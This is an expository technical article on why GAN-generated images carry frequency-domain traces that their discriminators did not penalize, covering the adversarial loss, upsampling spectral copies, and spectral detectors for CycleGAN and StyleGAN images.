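# Frequency-domain artifacts in GAN images and the discriminators that did not penalize them

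## How a GAN learns from its discriminator, and what an image spectrum shows

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers (or, in some versions, an input image) into a new image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) recounts how GANs went on to produce high-quality images and how diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, later improved on them.

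From 2019 on, researchers examining GAN images found regular traces that the discriminator had not penalized. The traces appear in the frequency spectrum, which describes an image by how coarse or fine its patterns are instead of by its pixels.

The discriminators of that period were large. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) describes one with 23.1 million trainable parameters for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector, a classifier trained to recognize generated images after the generator is finished. It had four convolution layers and about 170,000 parameters. Using the frequency content of images of 128 by 128 pixels, it told photographs and the output of four GANs apart with more than 99% accuracy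 across the five classes. One of the four was a smaller version of the GAN by Karras and colleagues.

The detector had an easier task in one respect, because it dealt with finished generators, while a discriminator's generator changes after every training step. But Frank and colleagues found similar traces across several GAN designs and image collections, so the traces are unlikely to have resulted merely from when training stopped.

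### The game and its loss

Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of real images and $p_g$ the distribution of the generator's output. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate that image $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from the random numbers $z$. Goodfellow and colleagues tied the two networks together through a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big(\log D(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big(\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big)$$

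The first term is largest when the discriminator gives real images values near 1, and the second when it gives generated images values near 0. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise $V$ and adjusting the generator to lower it, using small batches of images. Fully optimizing the discriminator before each generator step would require too much computation and, on a limited set of images, would cause overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore took one discriminator step per generator step in their experiments.

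Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the generator's half of the loss. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, and $\log(1 - D)$ then hardly changes as the images improve. If $s$ is the discriminator's raw score, with $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$, so at $D = 0.001$ the generator gets almost no signal. They instead trained the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$, which has slope $1 - D$, or 0.999 at the same point. Image GANs commonly use this "non-saturating" loss.

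Neither version of the generator's loss refers to the real images. As Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out, everything the generator learns about the training data comes through the discriminator. For any one parameter $\theta$ of the generator, the signal is

$$\frac{\partial \log D(G(z))}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta}$$

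where the sum runs over the pixel values $x_i$ of the generated image. Each product combines the sensitivity of the discriminator to a pixel with the sensitivity of that pixel to the generator's parameter. If a change to the image leaves $D$ where it was, the generator has no reason to make that change, however much closer it would bring the image to a photograph.

### The optimal discriminator

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple form. A single image $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$ to the value of the game. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1-D(x))$, and hence

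$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If an image is three times as probable under the real distribution as under the generator's, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.75. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this output as a local density ratio, meaning that its value at $x$ depends only on the relative sizes of the two densities at that point.

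With this discriminator, the value of the game is $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. That divergence compares each distribution with the average of both, and it is zero only when they are equal. The generator therefore does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, where $D^*(x) = 1/2$ for every image. Because every image would then be equally likely to have come from either source, no classifier could do better than 50% on equal numbers of real and generated images, even with a larger network or with frequencies instead of pixels as input.

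The theorem assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, but real training meets neither condition. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes the discriminator as an ordinary binary classifier that can underfit or overfit. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that when the discriminator is not optimal, the generator minimizes only a lower bound on the divergence, which does not guarantee that the divergence itself falls. For example, a discriminator that receives only blurred copies of all images cannot distinguish generated images from real ones once the blurred versions match, even if the sharp versions still differ.

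### What a detector's accuracy proves

Detection results say something exact about the two distributions. Suppose a test set holds real and generated images in equal numbers, and a detector labels as "generated" every image that falls in some set $A$. It is right about a share $p_g(A)$ of the generated images and a share $1 - p_{\text{data}}(A)$ of the real ones. Its accuracy $a$ is the average of these two shares, so

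$$2a - 1 = p_g(A) - p_{\text{data}}(A)$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set whatever. It cannot be smaller than the difference at this particular $A$, which yields

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) \ge 2a - 1$$

Tang (2020), in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, states this bound for GANs. An accuracy of 75% implies a distance of at least 0.5, and an accuracy of 100% implies a distance of 1, the maximum. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, interpret this distance as the fraction of probability mass that would have to change in one distribution to make it equal to the other. At a distance of 0.5, half of the generator's output would have to be different images.

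The bound is exact for the best possible classifier, which is the optimal discriminator with a cutoff at one half. This classifier's error rate is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, a result that *Mimic and Classify* (2018) quotes as folklore. Michel and Näf also use the fact that no function of the data can increase the total variation distance. Therefore, if a detector can tell real images from generated ones using only a spectrum, or a few numbers computed from one, the distributions of the images themselves must differ.

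Because test sets are finite, the measured accuracy needs a correction for chance. Michel and Näf subtract a multiple of the estimated standard error. For a detector that is right on 75% of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, this reduces the lower bound on the distance from 0.5 to about 0.486 at the 95% level. Their formula gives no correction at 100% accuracy, because the estimated standard error is then zero. By an exact calculation, no mistakes in 10,000 images is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.03%, which still puts the distance above 0.999.

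A poor score proves much less, because accuracy near 50% can also occur when a defect is rare or the detector is weak. In one of Michel and Näf's simulations, the second distribution was the same as the first except that 1% of its draws came from a different distribution. A random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, found no significant difference with the usual cutoff of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 of 10,000 draws from the altered distribution and 13 of 10,000 from the original, a clear difference.

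A distance of 1 also doesn't mean that anyone can see the difference. If the first pixel of every photograph had an even brightness value and the first pixel of every generated image an odd one, the distance would be 1 and the images would look equally real. There is also a theoretical reason to expect perfect separability. A generator that turns 512 random numbers into an image of about three million values can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. Tang notes from earlier work that, under fairly mild conditions, some classifier can then separate the generator's output from real data without error. The existence of a perfect detector is therefore unremarkable, but the success of such simple detectors still needs explaining, because they rely on a difference that training would have rewarded a much larger network for using.

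The bound also applies to the images as stored, including the effects of any earlier processing. If the photographs in a test set went through JPEG compression and the generated images did not, a detector may score 100% by recognizing compression. The distance between the two sets of files will then really be 1, but we would learn little from it about the generator. Training images also carry traces of earlier processing. Karras and colleagues found aliasing, compression marks and blur in CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity faces, and observed that their generator reproduced some of these flaws.

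GAN researchers usually report another measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares the means and covariances of the features that Inception, a trained image classifier, computes from real and generated images. A lower FID is better. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced the StyleGAN generator in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* and lowered FID on a collection of face photographs from 8.04 to 4.40. Frank and colleagues later separated StyleGAN's faces from those photographs with a linear rule that made no errors on the test set, so the total variation distance between generated and real images can evidently be close to 1 even when FID is low.

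### Spatial frequency and the two transforms

A spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across an image. A sky that shades from light to dark and back once between the left and right edges has a horizontal frequency of 1. Fine stripes that repeat 200 times have a frequency of 200. Smooth areas consist mostly of low frequencies, while edges, hair and grain also contain high ones.

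The two-dimensional Fourier transform measures how much of each pattern an image contains. For a grey image $I$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, define it as a sum over all pixels $(x,y)$:

$$\hat I(k,l) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} I(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i\,(kx/H + ly/W)}$$

The formula multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by a wave that completes $k$ cycles in one direction and $l$ in the other, then adds up the products. The products largely cancel unless the image contains that wave. The sum is a complex number whose size gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives its position. The power spectrum $S(k,l) = |\hat I(k,l)|^2$ keeps only the strength.

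Frank and colleagues worked with a close relative, the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. Apart from a scaling factor, its coefficients for an image of $N$ by $N$ pixels are

$$C(k,l) = \sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} I(x,y)\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(x+\tfrac12\big)k\Big)\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(y+\tfrac12\big)l\Big)$$

These coefficients are real numbers, and $k$ counts half-cycles instead of full ones. In a picture of the coefficients, the lowest frequencies are in the top left corner and the highest in the bottom right. Frank and colleagues averaged such pictures over 10,000 images and plotted them on a logarithmic scale, because the coefficients shrink so quickly towards the high frequencies that a linear plot would show little besides that drop. Both transforms are reversible, so they neither add nor remove information, but they may concentrate a pattern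 spread thinly over a million pixels into a handful of coefficients, where a simple classifier can use it.

A pixel grid can only hold frequencies up to a limit, called the Nyquist frequency. The fastest pattern along a row alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so a row of 1024 pixels can hold at most 512 cycles. Schwarz and colleagues measure the limit along the diagonal of the spectrum, where horizontal and vertical frequencies combine to $H/\sqrt2$, or about 724 for an image 1024 pixels on each side.

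Many studies compress the power spectrum further by averaging it over all directions, which leaves one value for each distance from zero frequency. The result is called the reduced spectrum. In Schwarz and colleagues' version, the distance $r$ runs from 0 to 1, with 1 at the diagonal Nyquist frequency. The curve is easy to plot and compare, but averaging dilutes a sharp peak in one direction, such as a regular grid produces, with everything else at the same distance. Also, the horizontal and vertical axes end at $r \approx 0.71$, so beyond that point the curve describes only roughly diagonal patterns.

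### How power falls with frequency

The average power in the spectra of photographs falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the frequency and $\alpha$ is about 2. Frank and colleagues cite several studies, going back to 1987, that measured this. Power falls with frequency because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so slow changes account for most of an image. With $\alpha = 2$, the wave at frequency 512 has $1/512^2$, or about 1/262,000, of the power of the wave at frequency 1. A wave's height is proportional to the square root of its power, so the wave at frequency 512 is 1/512 as high. If the slowest wave swings through 100 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, the wave at frequency 512 swings through about a fifth of one level.

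No single wave of that size is visible, but the number of waves at a given distance from zero frequency grows in proportion to that distance, and together these faint waves make up much of an image's grain and sharpness. Even so, all the waves near frequency 512 carry only about 1/512 of the total power of those near frequency 1. Any loss that adds up squared pixel differences therefore barely penalizes a generator that gets the highest frequencies completely wrong. A discriminator does not compute such a sum, and in principle it can give faint patterns any weight.

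### Blind spots and their possible causes

From here on, a blind spot means a difference between real and generated images that the discriminator penalizes too weakly for training to remove. Whether a penalty is too weak depends on how much the generator needs in order to change, so the cause can lie in either the discriminator or the generator. The formula for the generator's signal is a product of two sensitivities and allows three explanations for a blind spot.

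The discriminator may be unable to represent the difference. A network that began by averaging each block of two by two pixels could not detect a fine checkerboard, because the light and dark squares cancel and the output is the same with or without the pattern. The first factor in the product is then zero in that direction. Actual discriminators apply learned filters before they shrink the image, and a filter can convert a checkerboard into a signal that remains after the averaging. Whether the filters do this after ordinary training has to be tested. One test is to freeze the generator and train a fresh copy of the discriminator against it. If the copy learns to separate the images, its architecture can represent some difference between them. Testing the copy on images that differ only in the suspect frequencies can then show whether this is the difference it detects.

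The discriminator may also represent the difference but give it too little weight. Schwarz and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, attributing the problem to low-magnitude patterns rather than to high frequencies as such. The R1 penalty, a common addition to the loss that Karras, Laine and Aila used for StyleGAN's faces, could plausibly contribute because it discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output around real images. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance in pixel space, then removing a pattern of size $\delta$ can change it by at most $L\delta$, which is very little for a very faint pattern. R1 penalizes steep changes but sets no strict limit on them, so this argument shows only a tendency.

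The remaining possibility is that the signal is adequate but the generator cannot act on it. There may be no parameter settings that produce the right images, or good settings may exist that training does not find. Tang examined the second case with artificial data. In one experiment, a randomly initialized network produced the "real" data, 1,024 numbers at a time, and a generator with the same architecture had to imitate it, so a perfect solution existed. GAN training still failed to reach it by several measures of distance. The data were not images, and the result does not settle whether the generator or its discriminator caused the failure, but it shows that training can fail even when the generator has sufficient capacity.

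An experimenter can test the generator without a discriminator by training it to match a target image with a pixel-by-pixel loss. Any errors that remain must come from the generator or the loss. Most published explanations of the spectral traces begin with the generator, particularly with upsampling, the step that enlarges a small grid of values into a bigger one.

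## How upsampling copies the spectrum: the CycleGAN case

A generator usually upsamples in several steps, each typically doubling the width and height of the grid. Many generators use transposed convolution, which multiplies each value in the small grid by a kernel of learned weights and adds the result to a patch of the larger grid. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, identified this operation as a main cause of the faint checkerboard patterns visible on close inspection in images from many neural networks.

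### Uneven overlap

The kernel size is the width of each patch, and the stride is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring patches. If the kernel size is not divisible by the stride, some output positions lie in more patches than others. With a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2, input value $j$ contributes to output positions $2j$, $2j+1$ and $2j+2$, and the next input value's patch starts at $2j+2$. Even positions therefore receive two contributions and odd positions only one.

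In *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020) fed a row of ones through such a kernel with all three weights set to one. The input was constant, but the output alternated 2, 1, 2, 1 away from the ends. In an image, the horizontal and vertical patterns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others.

Learned weights could cancel the pattern. A kernel $(w_0, w_1, w_2)$ turns the row of ones into $w_0 + w_2$ at even positions and $w_1$ at odd ones, so a flat area stays flat only if $w_0 + w_2 = w_1$. Odena and colleagues report that networks have difficulty avoiding the artifacts completely, partly because a layer combines many such kernels and this restriction limits what the layer can represent. A kernel of size 4 gives every position the same number of contributions, but the two sums are $w_0 + w_2$ and $w_1 + w_3$, and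 training may still make them unequal. Networks with kernels of this size often produce milder checkerboards.

The pattern tends to be strongest in vivid colours. Odena and colleagues explain that a layer can produce the average colour by adding a learned constant, which has no pattern, but the transposed convolution must contribute more to produce colours far from the average.

Odena and colleagues also varied the upsampling in a GAN. When the last two layers used transposed convolutions, the images had patterns that repeat every two and every four pixels. When only the last layer used one, only the two-pixel pattern remained. When every layer instead repeated each value (nearest-neighbour interpolation) and then applied an ordinary convolution, they saw no checkerboard. The same differences appeared in untrained generators with random weights, so the pattern does not require adversarial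 training, although they found that the discriminator's gradients can contribute to it in some cases. They judged the images by eye, so they could have missed a pattern too faint to see.

### Why inserted zeros repeat the spectrum

*Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) described the same operation in terms of frequencies. Both transposed convolution and nearest-neighbour interpolation are equivalent to inserting a zero after every value and then convolving with a filter. The filter is learned in transposed convolution and is always a block of ones in nearest-neighbour interpolation.

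The effect of the zeros is easiest to derive in one dimension. Let $x(0), \dots, x(N-1)$ be the original values and $X(k)$ their Fourier transform, here without the scaling factor:

$$X(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i\,kn/N}$$

Zero insertion gives a sequence $x'$ of length $2N$ with $x'(2n) = x(n)$ and $x'(2n+1) = 0$. The odd positions add nothing to its transform, which leaves

$$X'(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i\,k(2n)/(2N)} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i\,kn/N}$$

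For $k < N$, this is the definition of $X(k)$. For $k \ge N$, write $k = k' + N$. Each term then gains a factor $e^{-2\pi i n}$, which equals 1 because $n$ is a whole number. Hence

$$X'(k) = \begin{cases} X(k) & \text{for } 0 \le k < N \\ X(k-N) & \text{for } N \le k < 2N \end{cases}$$

The spectrum of the longer sequence contains two copies of the original spectrum. In an image, inserting zeros along both the rows and the columns repeats the spectrum along both axes, which produces four copies.

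Take the sequence $(4, 2, 1, 1)$, whose transform is $(8,\ 3-i,\ 2,\ 3+i)$. Zero insertion produces $(4, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)$, and the transform becomes

$$(8,\ 3-i,\ 2,\ 3+i,\ 8,\ 3-i,\ 2,\ 3+i)$$

For eight real values, the fastest wave is at $k = 4$, and the entries at 5, 6 and 7 mirror those at 3, 2 and 1. The original sequence could not contain a wave faster than $k = 2$, so the values at 3 and 4 are new. The 8 at $k = 4$ is a copy of the zero-frequency value, which is the sum of the sequence. The value at $k = 3$ is a mirrored, full-size copy of the slow wave at $k = 1$.

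Nearest-neighbour interpolation now adds each value to the one before it, giving $(4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1)$. This multiplies the size of each entry in the spectrum by $2\cos(\pi k/8)$. Linear interpolation fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours, treating the sequence as circular. This multiplies the size of each entry by $1 + \cos(\pi k/4)$ instead.

| Frequency $k$ | Size after zero insertion | After nearest-neighbour filtering | After linear filtering |
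|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 3 (copy of 1) | 3.16 | 2.42 | 0.93 |
| 4 (copy of 0) | 8.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The nearest-neighbour filter removes the copy at $k = 4$ completely, but the copy at $k = 3$ is still about 41% as large as the original at $k = 1$. Linear filtering reduces this to 17%.

The table also connects the two explanations of the checkerboard. A flat area has only a zero-frequency component, and zero insertion copies it to the highest frequency on the new grid, a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel. A three-weight kernel multiplies that wave by $w_0 - w_1 + w_2$, up to a sign. This is zero exactly when $w_0 + w_2 = w_1$, the condition for a flat area to stay flat. With three weights of one, the alternating wave is a third as strong as the zero-frequency component. This matches the row 2, 1, 2, 1,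 which varies by 0.5 either side of its mean of 1.5.

### What the filter has to do

Everything that zero insertion puts above the old Nyquist frequency is a copy, so the filter that follows has to be low-pass, letting slow waves through and weakening fast ones. To match natural images, it must weaken the fast ones a great deal. Suppose a row of 128 values has a spectrum like a photograph's, in which the wave at frequency $k$ has $1/k$ the amplitude of the slowest one. Doubling the row with zeros puts a full-strength copy of the slowest wave at frequency 127, where a photograph would have a wave with 1/127 of that amplitude. The nearest-neighbour filter cuts the copy to about 1/81, which is still 1.6 times too high. The grids inside a generator need not have such spectra, but the calculation suggests why this filter gets much closer to a natural spectrum than zero insertion alone, without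 matching it.

*Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) derives the same copies and describes the ideal filter for removing them. This filter passes all frequencies below the old Nyquist frequency equally and blocks all those above it. Its kernel is a sinc function, $\sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$, whose ripples shrink with distance but never end, so kernels two or three pixels wide can only approximate it roughly. Wider kernels approximate it better but have more weights and are harder to learn.

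A filter can also be too strong. In the example, linear filtering suppresses more of the copy at $k = 3$ than nearest-neighbour filtering does, but it also halves the genuine component at $k = 2$ relative to the zero-frequency one. Even the ideal filter would leave the upper half of the new spectrum empty, while real photographs have some power there. The generator therefore has to create fine detail that the small grid could not hold. If it only removes the copies, the image is blurry, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a blurry image is easy to tell from a real one. Odena and colleagues struggled to make bilinear interpolation (the two-dimensional version of linear interpolation) work in their networks and suspected that it might suppress high frequencies too strongly.

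A transposed convolution's learned kernel does not have to be low-pass. In a GAN, it becomes low-pass only if the training signal rewards it, and that signal comes mainly from the discriminator. Accordingly, Zhang and colleagues still found checkerboards in many finished images. Training also only partly corrects the problem in audio networks. Pons and colleagues trained networks to separate the instruments in recordings, and those with transposed convolutions scored slightly better than those with nearest-neighbour interpolation, but informal listening still revealed leftover tones, especially in silent passages. In *dCoNNear* (2025), which concerns models of human hearing, trained networks with transposed convolutions still produced peaks that the target signal lacked, and nearest-neighbour interpolation did not suppress the spectral copies well enough.

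Each additional upsampling step adds more copies, because it also copies those made by earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues plotted the spectrum of a face from a generator with two such steps, with zero frequency at the centre, and found bright blobs at one quarter and three quarters of the width and height. These positions follow from the proof. For an image 256 pixels wide, the grid before the two steps is 64 wide. The first step copies the zero-frequency component to 64 cycles, and the second copies that wave to 192 cycles, the mirror image of 64. Those two points lie halfway between the centre and the edges of the plot and correspond to a pattern that repeats every four pixels. The second step also copies the zero-frequency component to 128 cycles, which lies at the edge of the plot and corresponds to a pattern that repeats every two pixels. Odena and colleagues saw the same two periods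 in their GAN.

Pons and colleagues give another reason why such peaks can be strong. Networks commonly set negative values to zero between layers and add learned constants, and both operations can shift the average of a grid away from zero. A large average means a large zero-frequency component, which the next upsampling step copies as a single sharp peak. In an untrained audio network, removing the constants and the zeroing operations from the first layer made the resulting tones much weaker.

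### Detecting CycleGAN images by their spectra

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a detector could use these traces to detect images from CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. CycleGAN converts images of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras, without matching pairs for training. It trains one generator for each direction and penalizes both generators if an image converted there and back differs from the original. Each generator shrinks its input twice and then enlarges it twice using transposed convolutions with a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2, which overlap unevenly.

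CycleGAN's discriminator classifies overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels instead of whole images. Each patch is wide enough to hold 35 repetitions of a two-pixel pattern and 17 of a four-pixel one, so the small patch size can't explain why the discriminator didn't penalize the traces left by upsampling.

The experiment covered 14 image categories, among them horses, zebras, apples, satellite images, building facades and paintings by Monet. Each category contained real images and CycleGAN's imitations, so the horse category held photographs of horses and horses that CycleGAN had made from zebras. Zhang and colleagues trained each detector on a single category and tested it on all 14. The detector was ResNet-34, an image classifier pretrained to recognize objects in ImageNet, a large photo collection. One version took the pixels as input, and the other took the logarithm of each colour channel's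 Fourier spectrum, without the position of each wave.

On horses, the detector was 99.2% accurate with pixels and 100% with spectra. Pixels therefore gave the network enough information to separate CycleGAN's finished horse images from real ones, although it may have used flaws other than the spectral copies. The gap was larger across all 14 categories, where the horse-trained detector averaged 81.2% with pixels and 92.9% with spectra. On zebras, it scored 78.5% and 99.6%. A detector trained on pixels can rely on features specific to horse pictures, whereas the upsampling traces appear whatever the image shows.

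Detectors trained on spectra had the higher average accuracy for 11 of the 14 training categories, but three of those comparisons are doubtful. The pixel detectors trained on Ukiyo-e prints, Van Gogh and Cezanne have identical scores in every test category, averaging 55.9%. Their accuracies for horses and zebras add up to exactly 100%, as do those for summer and winter landscapes and for apples and oranges. This would happen if the detectors labelled every image "generated", because the generated images in each of these categories are made from the real images in its partner category. Between 73% and 79% of the images in their training sets were generated, which may have biased them toward that label. Without these three training categories, the average advantage of spectra falls from about 12 percentage points to 6.

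Zhang and colleagues divided the spectrum into low, middle and high bands with about equal numbers of values and trained a detector on each. The detectors trained on the middle and high bands worked better than the one trained on the low band, which fits where upsampling places copies of the spectrum.

### AutoGAN: training fakes without the target GAN

Zhang and colleagues then built AutoGAN, which makes training examples for a detector without images from the GAN it should recognize. AutoGAN trains a generator of the same design as CycleGAN's to reproduce the real images it receives. The loss combines a discriminator term with the absolute pixel difference between input and output. The output looks almost identical to the original but carries upsampling traces, even though the generator had the correct value of every pixel as a target. A detector then learns to separate the originals from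 these reconstructions. Its developer needs to know the general design of the target generator, but not its weights.

A detector trained on the spectra of horse photographs and their AutoGAN reconstructions averaged 94.0% accuracy on the CycleGAN images, slightly more than the 92.9% for the detector trained on CycleGAN's own horse images. This is good evidence that the traces come from the generator's design and not from the particular translation it learned. When trained on pixels instead of spectra, the AutoGAN detector reached only 65.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difference in quality between the reconstructions and real CycleGAN output.

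The results depended heavily on the training images, as these average accuracies over the 14 categories show:

| Training images | CycleGAN fakes, pixels | CycleGAN fakes, spectra | AutoGAN fakes, spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 81.2% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| Landscape photographs | 85.4% | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| Satellite images | 75.3% | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| Monet paintings | 77.5% | 94.7% | 58.0% |
| Building facades | 66.8% | 66.4% | 49.1% |
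| Apples | 63.7% | 57.1% | 57.9% |
| Oranges | 70.3% | 52.7% | 52.2% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results in the apple, orange and facade rows to heavy compression, which had removed much of the high-frequency content from those photographs. The apple-trained detector was perfect on apples and oranges but labelled nearly all the paintings "real". The horse-trained detector recognized the generated apples with 99.4% accuracy, so those images do carry usable traces. Compressed photographs therefore seem to be poor material for learning what the traces look like.

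Only the AutoGAN detector had trouble with paintings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training sets were too small. They also suggest that CycleGAN's imitations of paintings help a detector more because they keep some of the varied frequency content of the photographs CycleGAN started from. The AutoGAN detector did better with a more varied training set, averaging 92.3% when trained on 4,000 images from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

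### Where the spectral detectors failed

Almost every spectral detector that had not trained on satellite images did poorly on them. The horse-trained detector scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and its AutoGAN counterpart scored 63.5%, though the COCO-trained AutoGAN detector reached 88.9%. Zhang and colleagues note that the small, regular buildings in these images produce a tilted pattern in their spectra, unlike that of the other categories. The generated satellite images still had detectable flaws. An earlier detector designed for image forensics reached 99.6% on them in a benchmark that trains on the other categories and tests on the one left out, while the spectral detector reached 60.7%.

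On that benchmark, spectra also have a smaller general advantage when there are many categories to learn from. Average accuracy was then 92.0% for pixels, 95.9% for spectra and 97.2% for AutoGAN spectra. *Detection, Attribution and Localization of GAN Generated Images* (2020) later reported 98.2% on the CycleGAN images with another method.

Changing only the upsampling step tests the explanation more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of CycleGAN with nearest-neighbour interpolation instead of transposed convolution. A spectral detector trained on images from the transposed-convolution version was 93.1% accurate on other images from that version, but only 54.0% accurate on images from the nearest-neighbour version. A detector trained on nearest-neighbour images reached 97.5% on images of that kind, and one trained on both kinds reached at least 93% on each. Interpolation therefore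 changes the traces and makes checkerboards less visible, but it still leaves traces that a detector can use.

Results on other GANs also depended on the generator's design. The spectral detector trained on CycleGAN was 100% accurate on StarGAN, whose generator also has two transposed convolutions, while the pixel detector was 65.1% accurate. On GauGAN, which has five nearest-neighbour steps, the spectral detector scored 50.3%. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019) calls generalizing across generation methods "a significantly harder task" than generalizing across CycleGAN's categories. *A universal detector of CNN-generated images using properties of checkerboard artifacts* (2021) compares detectors on 11 generators and reports a mean average precision (out of 100) of 82.7 for a detector using only spectra and 91.2 for the pixel detector from the 2019 work.

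Ordinary image processing can also destroy the traces. The horse-trained spectral detector's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 48.1% when the generated images were JPEG-compressed, and to 74.8% when they were resized. Retraining on processed images raised accuracy to 89.3% for compression and 97.3% for resizing. But Zhang and colleagues describe processing only the generated images, so the retrained detectors may have partly learned to recognize compression or resizing. The resizing result strengthens this suspicion because it is higher than the accuracy on unprocessed images.

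## A linear classifier that separates StyleGAN faces from photographs

Zhang and colleagues used a deep pretrained network as their detector, which could have picked up almost any regularity in the spectra. Frank and colleagues tried a much simpler, linear detector on StyleGAN's faces. They took 16,000 photographs from StyleGAN's training set and 16,000 faces from its generator, all 1024 by 1024 pixels. They used 10,000 images of each kind for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 5,000 for testing.

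A linear detector multiplies each input value $v_i$ by a learned weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The classifier labels the image "generated" if $s$ is above zero. Frank and colleagues call their version ridge regression, although they trained it with an ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on large weights. It classified 75.78% of the test images correctly from pixel values, and all of them from the logarithms of the cosine coefficients.

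### Why the logarithm matters

The cosine transform cannot explain this improvement by itself. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, $C_j = \sum_i T_{ji}\,x_i$, so a linear rule on the coefficients is also a linear rule on the pixels:

$$b + \sum_j w_j C_j = b + \sum_i \Big(\sum_j w_j T_{ji}\Big) x_i$$

Taking the logarithm of each coefficient's size changes what a linear classifier can detect. Suppose that 10,000 of the million coefficients in a grey image vary around zero in a bell curve, and that they vary 10% more widely in generated images than in photographs. Without the logarithm, any weighted sum of these coefficients also varies around zero, 10% more widely in generated images, and the best cutoff on that sum is right only 51.2% of the time.

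Taking logarithms turns the extra 10% into a constant shift of $\log 1.1 \approx 0.095$ in every coefficient. The logarithm of the size of a bell-curve variable has a standard deviation of about 1.11, however wide the curve is. If the coefficients are independent, the sum of 10,000 logarithms shifts by 953 and has a standard deviation of 111. A cutoff halfway between the two averages misclassifies about one image in 100,000.

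The coefficients of real photographs are not independent, because a sharp or high-contrast photograph has larger values at many frequencies at once. A linear rule on logarithms can correct for this too, because the difference $\log|C_1| - \log|C_2|$ is the logarithm of a ratio, which stays the same when contrast scales both coefficients equally. The detector can therefore compare coefficients with their neighbours at the frequencies where upsampling leaves copies.

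Frank and colleagues also shifted and rescaled the logarithms to zero mean and unit variance, so that faint and strong frequencies vary on the same scale. In pixels, a wave 1/500 as high as another needs weights 500 times as large to change the score equally, and the penalty on large weights discourages that. A linear detector on pixels therefore has trouble with faint patterns even when they look the same in every image. Its 75.78% accuracy suggests that StyleGAN's faces also contain some stronger regularities at fixed positions.

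### Three upsampling filters

To see whether better upsampling would defeat the detector, Frank and colleagues compared StyleGANs with three different filters, trained on photographs of bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels. The binomial filter blurs more than bilinear interpolation, which in turn blurs more than nearest-neighbour interpolation. The linear detector's accuracy on each was:

| Upsampling in the generator | Pixels | Log coefficients |
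|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 74.77% | 98.24% |
| Bilinear | 62.13% | 85.96% |
| Binomial | 52.64% | 84.20% |

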